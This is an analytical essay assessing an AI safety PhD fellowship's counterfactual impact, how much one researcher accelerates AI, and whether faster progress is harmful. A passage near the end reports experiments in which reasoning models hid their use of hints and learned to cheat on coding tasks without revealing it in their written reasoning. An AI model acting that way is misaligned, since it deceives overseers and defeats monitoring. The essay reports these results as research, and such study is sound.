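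A fellow's move into a company is weak evidence of influence too. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. At the 2022 rate, 29 of the 41 fellows would have gone into industry without the fellowship. The 71% includes people who went to banks and carmakers, so it isn't a base rate for capabilities work, but it does mean that a critic can't assume every fellow at a company went there because of the programme.

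Fellows' own accounts of what the award changed would help, but they are hard to find. Thesis acknowledgements are a poor substitute, because a student would thank a funder whether or not the award had changed anything.

Julian Hazell's account of a different Open Philanthropy grant is an example of what useful testimony might look like. Hazell, who now works on AI governance at the funder, credited one of its career development grants and a fellowship at another organisation with making him a useful contributor much faster. He also thought he would probably have entered the field anyway. If so, the funder can attribute much less of his work to the grant than if it had changed his mind about entering the field.

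### What the funder's surveys measured

Open Philanthropy has twice asked people what shaped their careers, in 2020 and 2023. Neither survey was an evaluation of the fellowship.

For the 2020 survey, the funder asked advisers to recommend people who were doing, or interested in, work such as reducing risks from AI and pandemics, and whose careers looked especially valuable. Advisers were supposed to recommend someone only if they would rather lose a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than see that person barred from the field. Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, sent 242 invitations and got 217 replies.

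A 90% response rate is excellent, far above MATS's 46%. It removes most of the concern about bias in who chose to answer, but not about bias in who was invited. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories" and said they captured very little about people who had started towards this work and then changed course.

In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named something the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. This survey too probably missed people who had left for capabilities work, though its respondents included some employees of AI laboratories.

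Suppose one programme steers 10 people into safety, and another steers 10 into safety and 30 into capabilities. A survey of people in safety would reach 10 from each, so the two programmes would get the same score, however many people the second had sent into capabilities.

The 60% is also not an attribution share, even for the people who replied. Someone might list a university group, a book, a friend and a conference when any one of them would have been enough, so taking away the conference would have changed nothing. If all four were necessary, the whole career could be credited to each. Asking people what influenced them doesn't distinguish between these cases.

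Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first come across effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, before most people start a doctorate. If the fellows, who were PhD students, were similar, much of what set their direction had happened before Open Philanthropy funded them. Many probably weren't similar, since Open Philanthropy recruited fellows from across machine learning, while most of the people it surveyed already had ties to its own community.

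### Programmes without comparison groups

In September 2026, a specialist in impact evaluation audited 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety, including MATS. None had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Those that discussed what participants would have done without the programme had only asked the participants themselves. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The audit did not cover the Open Philanthropy fellowship, but the public evidence on that fellowship is no better.

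The auditor cited a MATS survey in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen were likely to enter safety research anyway, so MATS might be crediting its training with results that came from choosing the right people. This is a reasonable worry, but although those alumni didn't need the money, they may still have needed the mentors. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines two quite different degrees of confidence.

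Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aimed to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that counting only careers that would never have happened without the program missed this. He also said Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. The funder may have done something similar for its own fellowship, but if so, outsiders cannot check whether it looked at capabilities careers.

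### What happened to people who narrowly missed other awards

Researchers who study science funding can separate an award's effect from selection with a *near-miss comparison*, which compares people who scored just above the award's cut-off with people who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally talented, because a slightly different reviewer or a little luck could have swapped them. If their careers then diverge, the award is the likely cause.

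*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who have recently finished a PhD. The research council ranks applicants and funds everyone above a line. The study compared applicants one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of success to breed more success.

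| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni itself. This was partly because some losers stopped applying. But even among those who applied for the mid-career grant, 44% of earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of earlier losers.

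The winners had better careers, but the grant did not lead them to publish more papers or attract more citations. An award like Open Philanthropy's might likewise have given a student confidence and a line on a CV without making the research better or faster. Even the line on the CV probably helped Brown little, because a laboratory that wanted to hire him could judge him by his work on Libratus.

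A much larger study suggests that the Dutch figures may be unusually big. The Research on Research Institute covered 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, with almost 110,000 applications. Its *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports that, across all applicants, 26% of early winners won later funding, compared with 15% of early losers. Near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. The researchers attributed about 3 of the 11 percentage points to the award and the rest to differences between the people. The 3-point estimate is uncertain because only about 1,700 applicants were close enough to the cut-off to compare.

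Because of selection, comparing only winners and losers would have given an estimate nearly four times the awards' actual effect.

Selection can also bias a near-miss study. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared applicants just above and below the line for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among those who stayed active, the applicants who narrowly missed a grant did better than those who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of publishing a heavily cited paper by 6.1% over the next ten years, and the near-miss applicants published 3.6 more such papers each. They did so although they received about $290,000 less from the institutes over the first five years, a gap that then disappeared. The paper's explanation was that early failure had made them stronger.

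The Research on Research Institute's team found a similar pattern but offered a more mundane explanation. Applicants with weak results tend to stop applying if they lose but carry on if they win, so comparing only the people still applying means comparing the best losers with nearly all the winners. When the team counted everyone, the losers' advantage disappeared. An evaluation of the Open Philanthropy fellowship could make the same mistake by following only applicants who are still easy to find.

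Other studies mostly agree that early awards do more for a researcher's funding than for their research:

- Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the last stage of competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council, half of whom won. They gave more weight to losers who resembled winners in age, past papers and earlier funding. Winners went on to raise more research money but did not publish more or get more citations overall. Women who won did get more citations than women who lost.
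- *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian winners in medicine increased their output no more than rejected applicants did.
- Stavropoulou and Viney also cite a study of US health research grants worth about $1.7 million each, which led to one additional paper over five years.

The British study's weighting method can correct only for recorded differences between applicants. If reviewers noticed originality that didn't show in an applicant's age or publication list, the winners would still have a hidden advantage. That bias should make awards look more effective than they are, which makes the lack of an overall effect on papers more convincing.

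### Evidence from PhD students

These awards went mostly to people who already had doctorates. The closest parallel to Open Philanthropy's fellowship is the NSF award that Hendrycks held, which pays students during the PhD and lets them choose their university and topic. The NSF also gives an "honorable mention" to strong applicants it doesn't fund, so researchers can compare the fellows with them.

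Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Ross (2018), in *The Effect of R&D Investment on Graduate Student Productivity*, used it to study students in the life sciences. They compared how much each group's output changed after the competition, which removes any fixed advantage the winners had at the start. *Funding for the Future*, a conference paper on the same NSF programme, describes the effect found in the life sciences as relatively small, and close to zero for women.

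The same comparison can cover careers as well as papers. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) applied it to the career paths of 3,678 winners and honourable mentions in several branches of science. NORC (2015), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, used a 2012 survey of people who won the award between 1994 and 2011 to examine which sectors they worked in and what their jobs involved. An evaluator of the Open Philanthropy fellowship would need to ask nearly the same questions, and also whether each fellow's job made AI more capable.

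None of these studies shows whether an award changes the *subject* a person works on. A biologist with an NSF fellowship might publish as many papers as she would have without it, but on a different disease. Open Philanthropy also offered regular meetings with other people thinking about where AI was going, which most of these funders did not. So the studies give good reason to doubt that the money made Brown or Gomez much more productive, but weaker reason to doubt that the community changed what some other fellow wanted to do.

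### A near-miss study of this fellowship

Open Philanthropy could run its own comparison if it kept its reviewers' scores. It turned down over 1,100 people from 2018 to 2021, and most of them probably have papers and jobs that are publicly listed. Even the 2021 class was five years ago, long enough for most of those students to have finished their PhDs.

The study might go like this:

1. Rank each year's applicants separately, since reviewers and standards may have changed from year to year.
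2. Publish the definitions of safety and capabilities work, and the comparison planned, before anyone looks up a career.
3. List the winners closest to each year's cut-off and the same number of rejected applicants just below it.
4. Ask people who don't know who won to classify each person's main work five years after the decision.
5. Compare the two groups, and report how many people in each could not be traced.

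Applicants gave Open Philanthropy their details for a funding decision. It would need their consent or another legal basis to use those details this way, and it should report only totals.

There were only 30 awards in those years, which makes a difference between fellows and rejected applicants hard to detect. Suppose 15% of the rejected applicants now work on capabilities. The table shows roughly how high the share among fellows would have to be for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% limit on false positives.

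| Fellows compared | Rejected applicants compared | Share of fellows in capabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (three a year, nearest the cut-off) | 12 | 68% |
| 30 (all of them) | 30 | 47% |
| 30 | 120 | 40% |

Adding more rejected applicants to the comparison reduces the uncertainty only a little, because it comes mainly from having just 30 fellows. It also makes the comparison less fair, because lower-ranked applicants differ more from the fellows.

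An effect that matters could easily be much smaller than this. If the fellowship pushed three extra people into capabilities, the share of fellows in capabilities would rise from 15% to 25%, and the study would probably miss the increase. Researchers would need about 250 fellows and 250 near misses to detect it reliably. At 30 awards every four years, Open Philanthropy would have had to run the programme for about 33 years to fund that many fellows. So a result of "no significant difference" would not show that the fellowship hadn't pushed people into capabilities, or that it had failed to help safety.

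Pooling the fellowship's data with data from other programmes would give more people to compare. The 17 programmes in the audit also reject most applicants, and many score applications. But a three-month course for people who already want to work on safety could easily have a different effect from five years of funding for a PhD student, so a pooled average might not be accurate for either.

It is also unclear how arbitrary the cut-off was. Open Philanthropy took twice as many people in 2020 as in 2021, from about the same number of applicants. If it set the number of places in advance each year, the best applicant it rejected in 2021 was unlucky. If it took everyone who met a certain standard, that applicant fell short of it, and there might be a real gap between the weakest fellow and the best rejected applicant.

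The original applications could make up for some of the missing numbers. They presumably describe what each person planned to work on in more detail than the published profiles do. Since plans seem to predict later work quite well, researchers could compare how far winners and near misses moved from theirs. If a near miss planned to study robustness and now trains frontier models, or a winner planned to make training cheaper and now works on oversight, researchers would learn more from that change than from the person's job title alone.

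Even a perfect version of this study would only describe people near the cut-off, and the best-known fellows may not have been near it. A commenter on the audit made this objection about training courses in general, saying that the top three participants often matter more than all the others combined. The auditor answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, and they apply to Hendrycks as much as to Brown. For people like them, asking somebody who was there would be more useful. Tuomas Sandholm, who supervised Brown's PhD, would probably know who would have paid for the rest of it without the fellowship.

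## How much can one researcher speed up AI?

If the award decided Brown's whole career, Open Philanthropy would be responsible for everything he has built since. It would still need to know how much earlier AI advances arrived than they would have without him. This *acceleration* depends on how much he contributed and on how soon someone else would have done the same.

### A formula for one more researcher

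Economists often assume that the speed of research grows as L to the power λ (lambda), where L is the number of effective researchers. Someone who achieves as much as ten median researchers counts as ten. λ reflects how well people work in parallel. Doubling the number of effective researchers doubles the speed of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

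Now suppose somebody worth m median researchers joins the field for T years. The number of effective researchers rises by the fraction m/L. If that fraction is small, progress speeds up by about λ·m/L, and after T years the field is ahead by roughly:

λ · m · T / L years

If λ = 0.5, L = 10,000 and T = 5, a median researcher (m = 1) brings AI forward by 0.00025 years, or about two hours. A researcher worth 100 median researchers brings it forward by about nine days. These inputs are illustrative, and the figure of 100 is a guess.

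L should also include the stars already in the field. If 100 of the 10,000 people are worth 100 each, L is nearly 20,000, and one more star gains about four and a half days instead of nine. If the number of jobs is fixed, the star displaces someone else, and m should be the difference between them. A star worth 100 who displaces someone worth 60 adds 40, which gains less than four days with L at 10,000.

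### Published estimates of the inputs

The best data on λ come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, cites an estimate of about 0.4 for human work on Stockfish. That may be too low for AI research, since it implies that 1,000 researchers would make progress only 16 times as fast as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general.

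*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, 1.40. This is the average of the estimates for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Taken literally, 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

That is hard to believe for a field where people often duplicate each other's work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reasonably rules it out by limiting λ to 1. The data behind the estimate are also weak. Ho and Whitfill used published papers to stand in for research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. The data also come from years when computing power was growing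 fast, so some of the gains attributed to people may have come from chips.

Researchers more often publish a related number, the *returns to research effort*, or r. It equals λ divided by β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If r is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. If AI systems fully took over AI research, their improvement could keep accelerating with r above 1, but would gradually slow with r below 1.

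| What researchers measured | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| The US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using counts of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| AI research, assuming inputs and efficiency both triple each year | 1 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the third from Ho and Whitfill, and the last from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The uncertainty is large, and for one of the three areas in the third row, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

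Using r instead of λ in the formula would be a mistake because, in this model, β doesn't affect the time gained as long as the field stays the same size. When ideas get harder to find, the extra researcher finds fewer of them, but so does everyone else, so the field would still need the same amount of time to match that researcher's contribution.

Growth in the field lowers this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If L started at 10,000 and doubled every year, our star would be 1% of the field in the first year and about 0.06% in the fifth. The five years of work would then gain about three and a half days instead of nine.

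### When computing power is the limit

The formula treats people as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends each dollar where it helps most, an input's effect on research should match its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Ho and Whitfill similarly guess that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending.

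Company accounts suggest that the share for people may be lower still. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Staff, including those who did no research, therefore made up 25% of the combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai.

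If people account for a third of the effect, the median researcher's speedup falls from two hours to about 44 minutes, and the star's falls from nine days to three. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1.

Dividing by three assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, which may be wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that researchers and computing power were good substitutes in one model. In a second model, where experiments had to be close to the size of the largest training runs, the two were strong complements. If that model is right, one more researcher adds almost nothing without more computing power.

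But scarce computing makes good judgement more valuable. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went on the final training of models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If one person's advice made the other $4.5 billion 1% more productive, that would be like giving OpenAI another $45 million of experiments. Brown's early belief in reasoning models could have been this kind of contribution, which is the best argument for giving him a very large m.

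This table puts the estimates together for five years of work, with a star again worth 100 median researchers.

| Case | λ | People's share of the effect | L | Median researcher | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.5 | All | 10,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |
| Low | 0.4 | One-third | 50,000 | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| Middle | 0.4 | One-third | 10,000 | 35 minutes | 2.4 days |
| High | 1 | All | 3,000 | 15 hours | 2 months |

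The 50,000 is GATE's rough figure for the number of AI researchers worldwide. The 3,000 is an illustrative figure for someone who thinks only researchers at the leading laboratories matter. Chan and colleagues say these laboratories employ thousands.

So a median researcher makes very little difference under any of these assumptions. The star's effect varies more than a hundredfold across them, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether a star is worth 100 people or 1,000.

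### How quickly rivals matched o1

The formula spreads a person's contribution evenly over time, which poorly describes someone who helps make one big discovery. In that case, it makes more sense to ask when the discovery would have happened without them. Reasoning models are a useful test because several companies released them within months of each other.

| Model | Public release | Days after o1-preview |
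|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

Without OpenAI, reasoning models might have arrived more than ten weeks later than they did, because DeepSeek and Google released theirs after seeing that o1 worked. OpenAI hid most of o1's working from users, but it announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A rival that had been unsure whether to spend millions of dollars on the idea now had a good reason to do it.

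Denain and Wu list several ways a company can catch up with fewer resources. It can read publications, hear rumours, train on a leading model's answers, study how that model behaves, or simply learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to use more of their research computing for final training runs. Final runs took up 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI, which is consistent with this explanation. But the share was only 12.3% at Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

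Catching up within months is also fairly normal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, close to the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. These lags show how fast companies follow a leader, but we can't infer from them how long the companies would have taken with nobody to follow.

Work that other teams had already done before o1 is better evidence:

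- In March 2022 Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, published *STaR*. They repeatedly trained a language model on its own written reasoning, keeping only what had led to correct answers.
- In February 2024 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*. It introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The method raised a small model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.
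- In August 2024 Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, showed that letting a small model compute for longer could sometimes beat using a model 14 times larger.

So DeepSeek had an important part of the method seven months before o1-preview, and Google's researchers were studying the central idea. But a gain of five percentage points on MATH would not have persuaded many executives to reorganise a company around reasoning. OpenAI's main contribution may have been to try the approach on a large scale and keep going when it failed. Without o1, a rival would probably have developed a similar model within a year or so, but that is a judgement, and a delay of only a few months is also plausible.

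Jesse Mu, who co-wrote *STaR* with three others, had won the Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2021. This complicates the defence that others would soon have done Brown's work anyway, because another fellow had helped make that work easier.

### Brown's share of the gain

Without Brown, o1 would still have been built, perhaps by the rest of the same team. OpenAI published Lightman's research on checking the steps of mathematical solutions in May 2023, and Brown joined the company that summer. OpenAI already had people working on reasoning, and they would have carried on without him.

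Suppose that without Brown, OpenAI would have released o1 three months later. AI as a whole would have fallen less than three months behind, because researchers would have spent some of that time improving other things, such as training data. If reasoning accounted for a third of all progress in those months, Brown brought AI forward by one month. The three months and the one-third share are invented, and a critic has to estimate the real figures.

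One month is a lot for one person to speed up AI. He worked at OpenAI for about 14 months before o1-preview came out. In the formula, with λ at 0.5 and 10,000 researchers, he would have to be worth nearly 1,500 median researchers to gain a month in that time. Someone who believes a few people's judgement drives the field may accept that figure. If it is absurdly high, then o1 would have come less than three months later without him, or reasoning mattered less to overall progress than assumed.

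### Whether Cohere moved the frontier

Gomez's best-known contribution, the Transformer, came before his award, so Cohere is the main thing to assess. The company has mostly adapted existing kinds of model for businesses and governments, and none of its Command models had o1's effect on what rivals were trying to build.

Cohere's researchers have published some methods that other developers use. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) showed that a simple form of reinforcement learning could beat the standard way of training a language model on human preferences. The method compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's other answers to the same question. DeepSeek's GRPO, also published in February 2024, uses nearly the same comparison, so the field would have had something very similar without Cohere's paper.

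Cohere could also speed up the frontier through competition. If a bank chooses Cohere over OpenAI, OpenAI has a reason to improve its products for banks. Revenue also pays for more chips and research, a feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model. But much of Cohere's revenue might otherwise have gone to a larger laboratory, which would have spent more of it on frontier research.

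Similarly, if 100 of Cohere's median researchers would otherwise have worked at the frontier, and contribute nothing to it from Cohere, the original formula gives a *delay* of nine days over five years. Nobody has published data on where they would otherwise have worked, so Cohere could be slightly speeding up the frontier or slightly slowing it.

The frontier model that Cohere plans to train could change this. The full US$5 billion of its new funding round would be about as much as OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but less than 1% of the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected the largest cloud companies would invest in 2026. Cohere would need both the money and an unusually good idea to advance the frontier by much.

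### When AI does part of the research

By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This could make an additional human researcher either more or less valuable.

Automating part of AI research would make human researchers more valuable if people were still needed for the rest. If AI did 26% of the work on each project, the same staff could concentrate on the other 74% and finish about 35% more projects. If AI did 90%, they could finish ten times as many. In the formula, one more star researcher would still gain the field nine days, but the field would get much more done in each of those days.

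If AI could do all the work as well as people, one more person would hardly matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more of it than today's systems do. With L at two million, the star's contribution falls from nine days to about an hour.

We are now somewhere between the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic estimate of about four times. They warn that such figures are hard to interpret, and that research could still stall on tasks that need human judgement, or "taste". But Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than experts which research ideas will work, a skill close to the one that made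 Brown valuable to o1.

AI may also make discoveries easier to replace. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, warns that teams may rediscover the same innovations in parallel and advises researchers to work out what will happen anyway. If many companies can set thousands of agents to work on a promising idea, the second company to succeed may do so only days after the first.

If computing power stayed fixed and AI began improving itself in a feedback loop, an early gain of nine days would bring all later advances forward by nine days, not months. But nine days could contain far more progress than they do now. In one of Chan and colleagues' calculations, AI research becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Nine days would then produce as much progress as three months at today's pace.

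Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising. Brown helped build o1 before then, when people still did nearly all the research, so the estimates for human researchers apply to that part of his career. Those estimates are less reliable for his current work on systems of many agents, which could themselves become AI researchers.

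## Is faster AI progress a harm, and how large?

If Noam Brown's work brought AI forward by a month, people had a month less to prepare for its dangers. They also got its benefits a month sooner, along with whatever they could learn about the dangers from early models. Open Philanthropy was unsure which mattered more. In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015), one of its staff, used a rough model and found that speeding up AI could slightly reduce the total risk of human extinction.

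### What people could do with more time

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that delaying AI would leave time for more safety research and policy work. A government that refuses to cooperate this year might agree next year, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She adds that a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny fraction of that time has to be used well for the delay to help.

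One developer's speed can also make others hurry. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, worth 10 units each. If they survive and only one of them has built, the builder takes the other's 10 units. These are your average results:

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
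|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

A company should wait if its rival waits and build if its rival builds, so one that looks determined to go ahead can push the others into building. OpenAI's release of o1 can't have pushed DeepSeek and Google into building advanced AI, since they were already doing so, but it may have made them move faster and test less.

More time helps only if people use it well. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant doubted that a one-year pause would much reduce a 4% risk. Safety researchers learn from new systems and from how people use them, and a pause would interrupt that. Another participant thought that a well-timed two-year pause would make an AI takeover less likely.

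### Why some months matter more than others

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have built the system they are worried about but have not yet released it. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it in their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it.

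On that view, saving a month before then could be worthwhile if developers later used it for the pause. But if competition prevented any pause, they would have given up a month of preparation for nothing. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Paul Christiano, who worked on training models from human feedback at OpenAI, makes a related argument. If few people work on a promising method, easy improvements go unmade. When companies notice, they can make those improvements all at once, and AI improves suddenly. Researchers call this build-up an *overhang*. Unused computing power can create one too, because a new method can immediately run on all the chips that companies already own. Making the improvements early uses up the overhang, so later progress is slower.

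In 2023 Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day, by improving language-model agents, would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI available would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers as a day in 2023. If g is the number of days given back and v is the value of each later day, the net loss from one day of acceleration is:

1 − g · v days

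With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the loss is zero. But Christiano thought any value of g from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. At g = 0, people lose the whole day, and at 0.9 they gain the equivalent of 0.8 days.

A speedup in AI progress as a whole can't be offset by slower progress later. Christiano pointed out that if everything sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner. He expected the offset to be largest for speedups in neglected areas. He expected better or more plentiful chips to speed up later progress too, so that the total time lost would exceed the initial speedup.

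Reasoning models were fairly neglected before o1, so Brown's work probably reduced the overhang. If every company had discovered the method two years later, they would have immediately applied it to larger models with far more computing power. AI might then have improved as much in a few months as it actually did in two years, leaving people little time to react.

But early success also attracts investment, which speeds up later progress. In the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2–5%, and estimated that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. If o1 had a similar effect on investors, it slowed later progress less than the overhang argument suggests.

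Speeding up AI by a week may also have done less harm in the fellowship's early years than it would have later. Christiano thought so of 2018, because so few people were then working to reduce AI risk. This argument is good for research that depends on having capable models, since speeding up an early stage of AI doesn't shorten the later ones. It is weaker for laws and treaties, because speeding up AI by a month in 2018 still leaves a month less to prepare them before powerful AI arrives.

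### Which technologies come first

Some writers care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall speed. They favor *differential technological development*, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. In a 2002 passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argues that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to make superintelligence safer, while superintelligence might do much more to protect people from nanotechnology.

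Suppose dangerous AI is due in January 2030 and a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems is due in January 2031. The world would have dangerous AI for 12 months before it had the detection method. If one fellow brings the AI forward by a month, that gap grows to 13 months. If another fellow also brings the detection method forward by a month, the gap returns to 12 months, but the AI still arrives a month earlier.

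Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, applies the idea to society as well as technology. He worries that fast development will produce extremely powerful tools before people know how to use them well, and suggests advancing philosophical sophistication and cosmopolitan attitudes. Both are hard to advance with a PhD scholarship in machine learning. A funder that cares about the order of progress would judge the fellowship mainly by whether it helped safety methods catch up with capabilities, and much less by whether it sped up AI as a whole.

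### The benefits of getting AI sooner

Beckstead compared the extra danger from early AI with the other dangers that AI might end, using a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe, advanced AI would make those risks negligible. Each year of acceleration would then avoid about 0.164 percentage points of risk.

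On the other side, he supposed that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, so losing one of those years would add 0.125 percentage points. Faster AI was therefore slightly better on balance, by about 0.04 points a year.

This result reverses if the risk from AI is above about 6.6% and everything else stays the same. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which spans that threshold. Beckstead had little confidence in the 2008 figures and called the overall effect unclear. The model also left out which country or company would get advanced AI first.

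Medicine is a more immediate benefit. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 with such medicine. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This is only the break-even point for expected years of life, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as a recommendation. His later models allow for safety progress and for people's reluctance to risk the years they already have.

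About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 5.2 million a month, or 0.06% of everyone alive. If AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it a month sooner would save as many lives as would be lost, on average, by raising the chance of human extinction by 0.06 percentage points. Medicines would take time to test and distribute, so the increase in risk that would cancel out the benefit is probably smaller.

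Bostrom's timing models make delay look worse than this. They convert 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or about 0.21% a month, which is more than three times the actual rate. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the models imply.

He also considers only people who are already alive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead starts from the concern that extinction would destroy the whole long-term future. Someone who gives much weight to future generations should accept far less than 0.06 points of extra risk to get medicine a month earlier.

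The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. So even people who care mainly about those now alive can disagree about how fast AI should advance, because they differ on how likely it is to kill them.

### What reasoning models did for safety

Reasoning models raised AI's capabilities sharply, but many also write out steps that people can read. In 2023 Christiano argued that building AI agents from readable steps was an unusually safe way to make powerful systems. If much of a system's ability comes from combining steps that people can check, the underlying models can be weaker, and so less likely to be capable of elaborate deception. A commenter expected developers to rely more on training whole systems by trial and error. Reasoning models combine the two approaches,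 because they write in steps but developers reward them largely for the final answer. That kind of training doesn't require the steps to fully explain how the model reached its answer.

Experiments in 2025 suggested that a model's written reasoning is useful but unreliable evidence of what the model is doing. Researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions that contained hints, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it. Researchers at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning made it much easier to catch the model cheating on programming tasks. But when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

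The benefit may therefore disappear if developers train models to write reasoning that looks reassuring, or switch to methods that don't use readable text. Brown also deserves only part of the credit. Christiano says that within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently discovered that language models could reason in writing. Readable steps would have existed without o1, though companies might have relied on them less.

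### Would a slower world have been less prepared?

Asya Bergal thought a slower world would have faced the same risks "more blindly" and with "less time to usefully prepare". Although slower progress means more time overall, the second claim makes sense if most useful preparation starts only when people can see what AI can do.

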